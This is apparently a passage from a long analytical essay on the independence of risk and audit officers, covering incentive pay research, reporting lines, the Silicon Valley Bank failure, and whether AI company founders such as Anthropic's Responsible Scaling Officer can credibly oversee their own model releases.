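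It is uncertain how much difference a rule would make. The GAO compared executive pay at three American banks that failed in early 2023 with pay at eight similar banks. Incentives made up a median of 86% of executive pay at the failed banks and 83% at the others. Every package included features meant to limit risk-taking, in line with federal guidelines. This suggests that a bank can formally follow the guidelines and still take dangerous risks, but three failures are too few for a firm conclusion, and the comparison covered executives, not risk and audit staff.

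### An experiment with internal auditors

Most research on incentive pay for control staff concerns internal auditors. *Incentives for dishonesty* (Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct test, with 95 professional auditors recruited at two conferences in Germany. Each auditor had three minutes to find the 10 wrong answers in a list of 30 sums. The auditors then received the correct answers and marked another participant's paper. For 50 of them, these marks alone determined what each of them earned.

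In one round, auditors earned money for their own scores, so they gained nothing by marking someone else's paper dishonestly. They reported an average score of 6.07, close to the true average of 5.96. In another round, pairs of auditors competed for a larger payment and under-reported their rivals' scores by 22.1%. When pairs shared their earnings equally, they over-reported their partners' scores by 16.4%.

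The round with shared earnings most closely matches the position of a risk officer whose bonus depends on the business she checks. Each invented point brought both partners €1. Still, 35 of the 50 auditors reported truthfully in that round, and 29 did so in all three. The average rose because a minority exaggerated. Eleven auditors gave their partner a perfect 10, though only two partners had earned it. The other 45 participants did the same tasks but were paid according to the experimenters' own marking, and they did not significantly inflate their partners' scores. The money therefore probably caused the inflation.

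The experiment may exaggerate how often auditors would lie, because participants knew they would face no consequences for false marks, whereas a working auditor could lose her job or professional standing. But participants took home only €46.15 on average, and a six-figure bonus is a much greater temptation. The published version, Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues' *Incentives for dishonesty* (2020), replicated the results with students. This makes it less likely that the results arose by chance, but the setting was no more like a bank.

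Bonuses tied directly to the audited unit's results seem fairly rare. Balafoutas and colleagues cite a survey of 450 internal auditors in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, more than half of whom had variable pay. That pay depended on the company's success in 43% of cases and on the audited unit's results in only 8%. So for most auditors, the practical question is whether company-wide bonuses do harm.

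### Company-wide bonuses

*The effect of incentive-based compensation on internal auditors' perceptions of objectivity* (Mohd Hanafi @ Omar, 2015) studied auditors in Australia and Malaysia and found that pay linked to company performance threatened their objectivity more than pay linked to individual performance did. This supports the rule that banks should judge control staff on their own work.

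*Compensation of internal auditors* (Eulerich, Mazza and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2003 study by Schneider in which auditors were more lenient about breaches of accounting rules when their pay depended on the share price. Neither owning shares nor having pay linked to earnings had this effect. The share ownership result is surprising, because auditors who own shares also gain when the price rises. Perhaps people treat a bonus differently from savings they already have, but the result may also not replicate.

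Evidence from real companies is weaker still. *CAE Remuneration and Financial Reporting Quality* (2021) surveyed the heads of internal audit at 219 UK-listed companies, 67% of whom had pay linked to company results. Those with performance-linked pay scored an average of 3.25 out of 5 for objectivity, against 3.70 for those on fixed pay. But they were rating themselves, on matters such as whether they avoided auditing operations they used to run. Chief executives also approved the pay of 44% of those with performance-linked pay and 31% of those on fixed pay, so the difference in objectivity could come from who controlled the pay rather than how the company calculated it.

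The paper also concludes that fixed pay leads to better financial reporting, but its figures give little support for this. It measures reporting quality by how closely a company's accounting adjustments match its cash flows, with lower numbers being better. The average was 0.077 for companies paying a fixed salary and 0.078 for the rest. Yet the regression gives fixed pay an effect of 0.964, three times the highest value recorded by any company in the sample. This is probably because the model has separate variables for fixed pay and performance pay, although every company had exactly one of the two. A regression cannot properly separate the effects of two variables when each is the reverse of the other.

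External auditors, who check a company's accounts for its shareholders, seem to worry when internal auditors' pay depends on company performance. *Does Incentive-Based Compensation for Chief Internal Auditors Impact Objectivity?* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2017) found that external audit fees were higher at companies with this kind of pay. The link was strongest for pay in stock or options. An earlier experiment, *The Impact of Internal Auditor Compensation and Role on External Auditors' Planning* (Dezoort, Houston and Peters, 2001), found that external auditors relied less on internal auditors who had incentive pay. Both studies show how external auditors react, and they might be too suspicious. But even if the internal auditors are honest, a company whose external auditors distrust them may have to pay someone else to repeat their work.

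The main evidence on the other side is a survey of 1,600 North American internal auditors, published by an auditors' research foundation and reported in FM magazine's *Internal auditors' job satisfaction higher with incentive pay, survey finds* (2014). About half of the heads of audit received bonuses based on profit or revenue. In a hypothetical case, respondents with profit-based pay were more willing to suggest writing down the company's inventory, which would reduce its profit. This is the opposite of what the bonus example predicts. But the respondents lost no money by being strict with an imaginary company, whereas participants in the German experiment gave up real money by telling the truth. The survey is therefore better evidence that auditors with bonuses know what they should do than that they would do it if it reduced their own pay.

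None of these studies tested risk officers. An auditor usually examines finished work, while a risk officer can stop a deal and lose the bank its profit. A profit-linked bonus could therefore affect risk officers more than auditors, though risk officers may also expect more blame if they approve a deal that fails.

### The case for paying well, and for a stake in survival

Someone who can find the flaw in a complicated deal can often get a job arranging such deals. If the business pays three times as much as the risk function, many of the best people will leave for the business, and those who stay will have to challenge colleagues who assume they were not good enough to move. The Financial Stability Forum warned in 2009 that low pay could reduce the quality of control staff and undermine their authority. Researchers sometimes measure a chief risk officer's standing by comparing the officer's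 pay with that of other executives.

This is a good argument for high pay, but not for a share of the profits. A bank can instead offer a high salary, or a large bonus for good control work. It must keep paying the salary in a bad year and cannot withhold it if an officer turns out to have covered something up. The bonus avoids both problems, provided that people outside the business decide who has earned it.

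Independence and good pay can also go together. In a survey of 212 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, Eulerich and colleagues found that those who reported directly to the audit committee tended to earn more, as did those with more professionally certified staff, though neither was shown to cause the higher pay. In the North American survey, auditors with profit- or revenue-based bonuses rated their job satisfaction at 3.94 out of 5, against 3.85 for the others, a small benefit to weigh against a possible loss of objectivity.

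A stake in the company's long-run survival is easier to defend. An officer who will lose a large sum if the bank collapses in eight years has a reason to look beyond this year's profit. Company stock gives her that stake only while she is required to keep it. According to the GAO, top executives at the three American banks that failed in 2023 received about $130 million in stock awards between January 2021 and March 2023, and disposed of about $214 million of stock in the same period.

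Stock also rewards gambling when a bank is close to failure, because shareholders have little left to lose and keep most of the gains if the gamble succeeds. Deferred cash that is paid only if the bank stays solvent avoids this problem. A risk officer gets the same amount however well the bank does, as long as it stays solvent, so the cash rewards her only for the bank's survival.

Even deferred pay can discourage an officer from reporting a loss. Suppose she discovers a hidden loss so large that telling the supervisor might bring the bank down. Reporting it could wipe out her own savings, so she might persuade herself to wait another quarter in case the market recovers. The board could promise never to cancel an officer's deferred pay over a loss that she reported promptly, but she would have to trust that whoever took over the failed bank would honor it.

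## To whom should the heads of risk and internal audit report?

When an officer decides to report a loss, her reporting line usually determines who hears about it first. If that person caused the loss or will look bad because of it, they may not pass the report on.

### One finding, four reporting lines

A hypothetical bank has $20 billion of deposits that pay almost no interest. Its treasury department, which the finance chief runs, assumes depositors will leave this money in the bank for five years on average. The risk function studies past withdrawals and concludes that four years is more realistic.

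The difference matters if interest rates rise. After a rise of two percentage points, each extra year of cheap deposits saves the bank 2% of $20 billion, or $400 million. Treasury reports that such a rise would cost the bank $400 million, but it has counted a year of savings that the bank probably won't get. The risk function leaves out that year and puts the cost at $800 million, which is above the board's limit of $600 million. To get back under the limit, the bank would have to sell long-term bonds or buy protection against rising rates, and either would reduce this year's profit.

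If the CRO reports to the finance chief, she has to take this finding to him, and he runs treasury. He can soften it by asking her to call the breach a "difference between models", or delay it by asking for another quarter of withdrawal data, which is hard to refuse because it sounds reasonable. He can also decide that four years is too pessimistic and close the matter without anyone above him knowing. Her only alternative is to go over his head, and he probably sets her bonus. Moore, who reported to the finance director at HBOS, had the same problem. One advantage of the arrangement is that the finance chief understands the model and could correct it within a week. The arrangement is also less dangerous when the finding concerns something he doesn't run, such as property lending.

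If she reports to the chief executive instead, the finance chief can argue against the finding but can't stop it. The chief executive may already have promised investors this year's profit, and he can tell the board that management is "refining its deposit assumptions", which is true but won't alarm them. But he can also order treasury to buy the protection tomorrow. The best reason for a CRO to report to him is that nobody else in the bank can act as fast.

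If the CRO reports only to the board's risk committee, no executive can edit her paper or hold it back. The paper may still have to wait for a meeting. The risk committee of KeyCorp, an American regional bank, met six times a year, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). Few directors can check an estimate of how long deposits last, so they will then ask the finance chief whether she is right. If he is persuasive, they may send her away to do more work. Reporting only to the committee does more harm later, because executives who see her as the board's inspector have a reason to tell her less. She found this problem only because treasury let her see its model.

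If the heads of risk and internal audit report to both the chief executive and the board committee, the chief executive can fix a problem and the committee can check that he has. This works best if both hear about the problem at the same time. If a CRO shows the chief executive a draft first, he may want to "agree the numbers" before the directors see two conflicting figures. After a few rounds of revision, the paper might say that a rate rise would cost between $400 million and $800 million. The CRO has then reported to both, but the directors still don't know that she thinks the bank has broken its limit.

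Regular private meetings between the CRO and the committee make this harder. Bankers call them executive sessions, although the other executives do not attend. When the sessions take place every quarter, the chief executive learns nothing from the CRO's attendance, but if the CRO has to ask for one, everyone can tell that something is wrong and that she has gone around her boss.

### Which decisions belong to which line?

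A bank can also divide the two lines by subject, so that the board has the functional line and the chief executive has the administrative one. This is the usual arrangement for internal audit. Suppose the head of audit wants to review treasury's deposit model. The audit committee approves a plan that includes the review, and the chief executive can't remove it. But he may still control day-to-day hiring. If he leaves two specialist posts empty, the review will slip into next year, and the delay will look ordinary to the directors. The functional line therefore has to cover the budget as well as the plan, and the head of audit has to tell the committee when a staff shortage is delaying a review.

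The division is less clear for a CRO. Auditors can do most of their work without the chief executive, but he needs the CRO's advice on which risks to take, often at short notice, so it makes sense for him to manage her daily work. That reasoning doesn't extend to her hiring, pay and dismissal, because whoever controls those can later punish her for an unwelcome finding.

### What the rules require

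International standards give banks some discretion over reporting lines. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) calls for a risk function with a CRO and "sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board" (quoted in Better Regulation's *Principle 6*, 2015). Stature means enough standing that executives take the CRO's objections seriously. A supervisor can check whether a CRO attends board meetings much more easily than whether anyone there listens to her.

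American rules are more specific. Under the Federal Reserve's rules for large bank holding companies, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the CRO "must report directly to both the risk committee and chief executive officer". The CRO must report emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management to the committee, and the CRO's pay must be consistent with giving an objective assessment of the company's risks. The rule doesn't explain how to divide the CRO's reporting between the committee and the chief executive, or what should happen when they disagree.

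The OCC, which supervises national banks, gives more detail in *Appendix D to Part 30*, its "heightened standards" for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Under these standards, the head of risk should be one level below the chief executive and have unrestricted access to the board. This rules out reporting to a finance chief, who would normally be on the same level. The board or its risk committee approves the appointment, removal and annual pay of the head of risk. The risk function should also tell the board when it has a significant disagreement with the chief executive over risk, or when the chief executive departs significantly from the bank's risk framework.

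In the deposit example, this duty would help the CRO because she could tell the chief executive that she has to report their disagreement, which makes reporting it less of a personal affront. But if he talks her into accepting the range of $400 million to $800 million, the duty no longer applies because they no longer disagree.

The OCC separates internal audit's two reporting lines. The audit committee approves the function's charter and plans, as well as the appointment, removal and pay of its head. Either the committee or the chief executive can oversee administrative matters. The IIA's standards, in effect since January 2025, make the same division. They apply to internal auditors in every industry but aren't legally binding.

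In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold for its standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. That would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight*. The OCC said it wanted to reduce the burden on the other banks and concentrate on the banks that pose the greatest risks. The threshold was still $50 billion on 24 August 2026. The proposal wouldn't change the Federal Reserve's separate requirement that a CRO report to both the committee and the chief executive. But the OCC would no longer explicitly expect the risk function at the 30 banks dropped from coverage to tell the board when it disagrees with the chief executive.

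### Why people may be less candid with the board

An experiment with internal auditors contradicts the assumption behind all these rules that people will speak more freely to directors than to their own managers. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, had 172 experienced auditors assess the risk of fraud, and varied both the level of risk and who would receive the assessment. The auditors saw more personal threat in reporting high risk directly to the audit committee than to management, and they gave lower risk ratings when they reported to the committee.

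One plausible explanation is that raising a concern with the audit committee has more serious consequences for the auditor than raising it with a manager. An auditor can tell a manager that some invoices look odd, hear an explanation and drop the matter. If she tells the audit committee, the directors will probably question the manager, who will know that she raised it, and she will have to keep working with him or her. If she turns out to be wrong, she has embarrassed a colleague in front of the board and lost some credibility. So she may wait until she is certain, or choose a milder rating that she can defend.

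Norman and colleagues also tried having auditors break the risk of fraud into parts and judge each one separately. This didn't have the benefits they expected, or the effects it has on external auditors. A more structured form may therefore do little to help someone who is worried about how the committee will react.

The result may not apply fully to risk officers. A high fraud rating implies that somebody may have committed a crime, but a CRO who thinks deposits will leave after four years is only saying that treasury is too optimistic. A franker report to management also may not do more good. The company may be worse off if the finance chief ignores a "high" rating than if the audit committee reads a "moderate" one. The experiment is a better argument for changing how audit committees behave than for ending auditors' direct reporting to them. Auditors have less to fear from directors who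 regularly ask what worries them and don't treat every answer as an accusation.

A candid CRO can also mislead the board if she has been misled herself. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost $6 billion on trades run by its London investment office. The bank had a CRO and a board risk committee, and the London office had a CRO of its own. Bank Director reported that the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told senators that the London office had misinformed senior managers, who passed the errors on to the committee. This explanation was convenient for Dimon because it put the fault below him, but it describes a real weakness of any reporting line, which can pass false information up to the board along with the true.

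The three directors on that committee may not have been well placed to notice. One ran a natural history museum, another a manufacturing and technology company, and the third had last worked on Wall Street in 1985. Experts disagree about how much this matters. Bert Otto, a senior OCC official, told the magazine that committee members need to understand their bank thoroughly but don't have to be risk experts, and that the important thing is to keep asking "Why?" A director can ask that about a deposit model without being able to build one, but she needs to know enough to recognise a bad answer.

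### Silicon Valley Bank

The CRO of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) reported directly to the board's risk committee, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). The bank served technology and life science companies, whose deposits tripled its size between 2019 and 2021. Government insurance didn't cover most of this money. SVB invested the deposits mainly in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review.

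In a letter of 31 May 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's bank regulator told SVB's directors that they made little use of their line to the CRO. The risk committee had held no executive sessions with the CRO, and both the risk and audit committees relied heavily on the chief executive to assess the performance of the CRO and the head of internal audit. In practice, the chief executive had taken over an important part of the functional line. A CRO in that position has good reason to care more about the chief executive's opinion of her than about the committee's.

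Internal audit should have been the board's other source of information about the risk function. But its head left the risk function out of the audit plans for both 2020 and 2021, despite signs that it was weak, and the audit committee didn't effectively challenge the omission. The risk function also had little power inside the company. Management's risk committees could only advise, while committees in the business lines made most risk decisions.

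### Eight months without a CRO

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* says SVB's chief executive made known in February 2022 that he intended to replace the chief risk officer (CRO). Laura Izurieta stopped acting as CRO in April and left the company in October, and Kim Olson took over in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023).

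The supervisors and the bank both concluded that Izurieta lacked the experience to be CRO of such a large bank. She, the board and the rest of management had all failed to see that a year-long programme to improve risk management wasn't working. Her departure was therefore not obviously a case of removing someone who objected.

While the post was empty, a committee of senior risk officers ran the function. Many of them were new and, as supervisors wrote in August, "still completing baseline assessments". It is unclear who on the committee would have told the directors that the chief executive was wrong, especially since any member might have wanted the vacant job.

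SVB made some of its worst decisions about risk in this period. It had broken its limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, the month Izurieta stepped aside, it dealt with the breach by changing its assumptions about how long deposits would last, which the Federal Reserve called "counterintuitive". From July it repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could meet withdrawals in a crisis. Management began to arrange more funding, but too slowly, and made the test's assumptions less conservative. Its updates to the board didn't properly highlight the bank's shortage of ready cash until November.

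The vacancy can't explain all of this. The limit breaches began five years earlier, and in April 2020 supervisors criticised the risk function for lacking authority, tools and resources. A capable CRO who arrived in April 2022 would have inherited a huge portfolio of securities that were losing value. She might still have objected to the new deposit assumptions and told the risk committee why, but that would have made a difference only if directors were willing to act. One SVB director told supervisors that year that controls always lag growth. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

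### What the supervisors could have done

SVB violated the federal requirement to have a CRO while the post was empty. Supervisors could have cited the bank, but after consulting staff at the Federal Reserve Board they decided not to, because it was actively looking for a qualified person. Their decision had some merit, since pressing SVB to fill the job quickly could have led it to hire another CRO without the right experience. Eight months is also not unusual for such a search. A former CRO of Citigroup's consumer lending group told ThinkAdvisor that his own post had been open that long before he joined.

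But according to the Federal Reserve, the problems described in the May letter were serious enough for supervisors to have recommended an enforcement action, which could have limited the bank's risk-taking, required extra reports to the board or brought in an outside reviewer until SVB had fixed its risk function. Instead, supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement with SVB on its board oversight and risk management, and the bank failed before they delivered it. They held back partly because SVB's profits still looked good.

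The Federal Reserve's own staff wrote its 2023 review in a hurry, which is an obvious weakness. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* page now describes that work as limited in scope and introduces a new inquiry led by an outside firm, Starling. Campbell (2026) notes in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that Starling's preliminary report, in September 2026, mainly assessed three earlier government reviews. According to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, Starling blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisors rather than deregulation. The 2023 review had partly blamed looser rules and a less assertive approach to supervision.

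Starling's second report came out on 30 November. It found that supervisors knew about serious weaknesses months before the collapse but never resolved the central problem of interest rate risk, according to CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), a Chinese news brief. The final report is due in early 2027. This dispute is mostly about why supervisors were slow. The evidence that SVB's directors neglected the CRO is stronger, because supervisors recorded it while the bank still appeared healthy.

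Supervisors may press less hard on such matters in future. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Those procedures don't bind the Federal Reserve, which supervised SVB. But an examiner following them in May 2022 might have found it hard to justify a complaint about a lack of meetings between a CRO and a committee at a bank still reporting good profits.

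## Can a founder or business executive also be the risk officer?

A reporting line to the board is only useful if the risk officer can tell directors something that business executives would not. If one person both runs the business and checks its risks, directors get only that person's view. Bank rules mostly forbid combining the two roles, but at AI companies, founders and a chief executive have held risk posts alongside their main jobs.

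### One person, two jobs

A hypothetical head of research promises the board in January that a new AI model will be ready in June. He is also the company's risk officer. The company's rules forbid releasing a model that gives useful help with a dangerous laboratory procedure in more than 10% of test attempts. In May a tester runs 50 attempts and finds that the model helped in six, or 12%. She asks for six weeks to improve the safeguards and test again.

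He reads the six transcripts and decides that two shouldn't count, because a student could have found the same steps in a textbook. That brings the rate down to 8%, and the model passes. He may well be right, since he knows the science better than she does. But he had no reason to reread the 44 attempts she had marked as harmless, some of which might have been borderline in the other direction. A separate risk officer might accept his argument too, but would not have promised anyone a model in June.

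He is also reviewing his own work. If the model learned the procedure because he chose to train it on more biology papers, holding the model back means telling the board that his choice caused the problem. Someone who holds both jobs at once can't leave the 12 months that the IIA wants between doing work and auditing it.

The tester has nobody else to go to. The risk officer is the person she disagrees with, and as head of research he also decides whether she gets promoted. The directors will probably see only a report that gives the rate as 8%.

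Changing his pay would not solve this, because even on a flat salary he would have made the promise, chosen the training data and been the tester's boss. Jo Dawson at HBOS and Christopher O'Meara at Lehman had a milder version of the problem, because they each gave up their previous job before taking charge of risk.

### The rules for banks and data protection officers

The Basel Committee's 2015 principles say that a chief risk officer (CRO) should have no management or financial responsibility for business lines or anything else that earns revenue. They also say the chief operating officer, chief financial officer and chief auditor should in principle not serve as CRO. The chief auditor earns the bank no revenue but has to check the risk function. The exception for small banks is narrow, and the Committee's example of a compatible second role is leading the work on one type of risk.

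The European Union's 2013 banking directive similarly requires the head of risk to be an independent senior manager with distinct responsibility for risk management. A small or simple bank may give the job to another senior person if there is no conflict of interest.

Job titles at AI companies don't match those at banks, so a more general test is useful. The EU's Court of Justice provided one in a case about data protection. EU law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer to monitor whether they handle personal data lawfully. The officer can have other duties as long as those duties don't create a conflict of interests.

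The data protection officer at X-FAB Dresden, a German chip manufacturer, also chaired the company's works council, the elected body that represents employees. The company dismissed him as data protection officer in 2017, and he sued. In February 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a conflict of interest may exist if an officer's other duties involve deciding the objectives and methods of processing personal data. It left national courts to judge each case on its facts, including the organisation's structure. That June, Germany's Federal Labour Court held that the two roles are normally incompatible, because a works council decides which personal data to request from the employer and how to use it.

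This officer was not an executive and had no sales target, and works councils often oppose management. The conflict arose simply because he would have been checking decisions he had helped to make. So someone can fail the test without having any financial interest in the outcome or any sympathy for the business.

In a case closer to that of a founder, Berlin's data protection authority had already announced a €525,000 fine against an online retailer's subsidiary in 2022. The subsidiary's data protection officer was also managing director of two companies that processed its data, so he was monitoring work he was in charge of.

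These rulings do not bind AI companies' risk officers, but the test is easy to adapt. An officer fails if their other job involves deciding which models to train or release, and how. A chief executive clearly fails, and so does a chief scientist who directs the training of new models. A head of security would probably pass unless the risk in question was poor security.

### What Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides

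Anthropic has promised to have a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The first officer was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, as his successor in October 2024. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a change since.

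Both men kept their technical jobs while they held the post. A chief technology officer or chief science officer seems bound to decide how the company builds its models, so both appointments probably fail the X-FAB test. How badly they fail depends on how the founders divide the work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives the officer six duties:

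- proposing changes to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to develop or release models, based on the company's risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports of possible violations
- deciding how to interpret the policy when its meaning is unclear

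Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December 2026.

Formally, this post is more powerful than Dawson's at HBOS, because the officer has to approve relevant releases. But the listed duties combine making decisions with reviewing them. If the officer approves a release and then receives a complaint that it broke the policy, he has to judge his own decision, even if he has no other job, much like a CRO who votes on loans.

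For the main decisions, staff experts first draft a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of the company's models and whether the benefits justify them. Other employees comment on it. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the officer then make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They send the report, their decisions and the employees' comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have decided. The Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

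The board and the trust must approve a report themselves only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, such as an argument that a model adds little danger because rivals already sell something similar. The policy doesn't specify who decides how heavily the case depends on competitors. If the chief executive and the officer decide, they also determine whether they need anyone else's approval.

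The board must approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust, but the chief executive and the officer propose them. It is unclear what happens if the two disagree. The officer's duty to approve releases suggests that he could block one, which would be a real check on the chief executive but not on the officer himself.

### More judgement, fewer fixed tests

Who the officer is matters more when the rules leave more to his judgement. A critic writing on the forum LessWrong, under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, objected that safety measures in the 2024 version depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan" and no longer on the results of tests chosen in advance. Anthropic said it made the change because fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests change often.

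That argument is reasonable. As the research head's 12% shows, a rigid limit can stop a model because of two transcripts that any expert would dismiss. But a company that replaces a fixed limit with expert judgement needs to be more careful about whose judgement it uses.

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy in its first year and found that it had finished one set of tests three days late. It concluded that the delay posed minimal risk. The new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six because, Anthropic said, the shorter interval had made staff rush. The delay was trivial and the company disclosed it voluntarily, but an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic relaxed the rule because it was bad or because it was inconvenient. An opinion from someone who didn't also run the research would have helped.

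Some of the people working on the policy are also close to the founders. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined in January 2025 to work on it and reported to Kaplan, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI safety strategy* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Karnofsky was a strong candidate because he had worked on AI risk for years and served on OpenAI's board. But if he thought a release was unsafe, he might have to oppose both his manager and his brother-in-law.

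Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Few employees could meet that standard, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to, so the company can't get that kind of detachment from its own staff, least of all from a founder.

### The founders' votes and the trust's directors

At an ordinary company, shareholders can replace directors who let the executives do as they like. Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, has a different arrangement. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, describes a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A company made up of the seven co-founders holds that share. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a co-founder and therefore belongs to the group that can outvote all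 other shareholders on those matters.

However, the trust generally elects and can remove a majority of the directors, and the founders' 50.1% doesn't count in those elections. So the directors who could overrule Kaplan and Dario Amodei mostly owe their seats to someone else, which gives them more independence than the HBOS or Lehman boards had.

Commentators disagree about how much this helps. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for general good governance rather than for AI safety. If so, its directors will struggle to challenge two scientists on whether a model is dangerous, especially as both men have already approved the report the directors receive.

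If Anthropic's own testers had a dispute like the one over the six transcripts, a tester who appealed Kaplan's decision would go to Dario Amodei, another founder, and then to a board chaired by Daniela Amodei, also a founder. Anthropic has a separate channel for reporting violations of its policy, but reading two borderline transcripts generously does not violate that policy.

### Sam Altman's committee seat

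In May 2024, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and three other directors who were not OpenAI executives: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Several of the company's technical leaders also joined. The committee's first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days and then make recommendations to the full board, on which Altman also sat.

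Altman was responsible for those processes, so he was reviewing his own management. He fails the X-FAB test more plainly than Kaplan does. But he had less power over the committee's conclusions than Kaplan has over a Risk Report, because the other three directors could outvote him. His presence at meetings was probably a greater danger than his vote, because an employee who thought the company was releasing models too quickly would have had to say so in front of the person who decided how quickly to release them.

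In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was no longer a member. The company said the committee would receive briefings on safety tests for major releases and could delay a release until it was satisfied.

His departure removed the conflict of interest on the committee, but its members still depend on his staff for information. That information can be wrong, as it was at JPMorgan, so an independent committee needs a risk officer who can tell members when it is. OpenAI now has a better place to take objections, but this helps only if someone inside the company is free to raise them.

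### Why a founder might do the job better

The bank cases also give a good reason to appoint founders. Paul Moore and Ronald Cathcart had the separation that the rules require, and both lost their jobs. No one can easily dismiss a co-founder who shares control of the company. Kaplan doesn't need an invitation to the important meetings, and a product team would find it very hard to hide a model's problems from him.

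He also understands the models, so he avoids the inexperience that weakened risk heads at Silicon Valley Bank and HBOS. An officer hired from banking or aviation might spend a year learning how AI companies train models, and would meanwhile have to take much of what the researchers said on trust.

Founders can stop a release as well as approve one. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's shares had begun trading less than two weeks earlier. A hired risk officer would have found it very difficult to impose such a pause on an unwilling chief executive.

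But this evidence is about a founder who wanted to stop. A risk officer matters most when the founders are wrong to want to go ahead, and in that case the founders' authority works against caution. The people who ordered the pause can also end it in the same way.

A company can have both a founder's knowledge and a separate opinion. Unlike the small banks that Basel exempts, Anthropic can easily afford two people, since it has $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's account. However, people with the right knowledge may be scarce.

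### A second opinion before the decision

The simplest remedy would keep the founder in place and add a second officer. Kaplan could go on approving releases as the executive responsible for them. The second officer, who would have no part in building or selling models, would receive the test results when Kaplan did and write a separate opinion that neither Kaplan nor the chief executive could edit. The board and the trust would read that opinion before the release. The release could go ahead if the two officers agreed; otherwise, the directors would decide.

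In the earlier example, the directors would then learn that the model had helped in six of 50 attempts and that the head of research disputed two of them. They might still approve the release, but they would know they were settling a disagreement.

Parts of this already exist at Anthropic. The board and the trust see employees' comments as well as the finished report, and Anthropic gave the trust a say over outside reviews in April 2026. The policy also provides for a third party to check roughly once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The employees' comments reach the directors only after the chief executive and the officer have decided. Sending the comments a week earlier would be a small change, since it would delay a decision by at most a week and these decisions take months to prepare.

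The second officer would also need a boss other than Kaplan. If he set the officer's budget and pay, the company would still have at most one independent opinion on risk. The board should therefore appoint the officer and approve any dismissal, as the OCC expects the boards of large banks to do for their heads of risk.

Finding a suitable person would be harder than changing the procedure. The officer would have to know enough about the models to recognise a bad argument from the people who built them. Most people with that knowledge work in research teams, and an officer who sat with those teams every day to keep up might come to see the risks as they do.

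## Should risk staff sit inside business units or apart from them?

Many companies place risk staff inside the business unit they check, and often have them report to the unit's managers too. These staff may come to share the unit's view of risk, but companies accept this arrangement because a separate department tends to find out about problems too late to change much.

### What lateness costs

A hypothetical bank starts designing a mortgage in January and plans to launch it in June. To speed up applications, the designers decide in the second week not to ask self-employed borrowers for tax returns. The extra defaults will cost the bank £3 million before it next redesigns the product.

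An embedded risk officer is in the meeting when somebody suggests offering a mortgage without asking for tax returns. Asking for them would add £50,000 to the cost of the project at that point, so she argues for it and has a good chance of winning. A separate risk officer gets the file after the bank has built the software and trained the brokers, when the same change would cost £4 million. Although he is completely independent, he should still approve the mortgage, because fixing the flaw would cost more than leaving it.

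Now suppose the extra defaults will cost £30 million. The bank should spend the £4 million and delay the launch, and the separate officer has no reason not to say so. Saying so is harder for the embedded officer, who lost the argument in January and settled for an extra question about income on the application form. If she objects in May, she has to admit that her compromise doesn't work and ask her colleagues to miss their launch date, just as her manager is preparing her annual review. She may also sincerely think the compromise is good enough, because she helped devise it.

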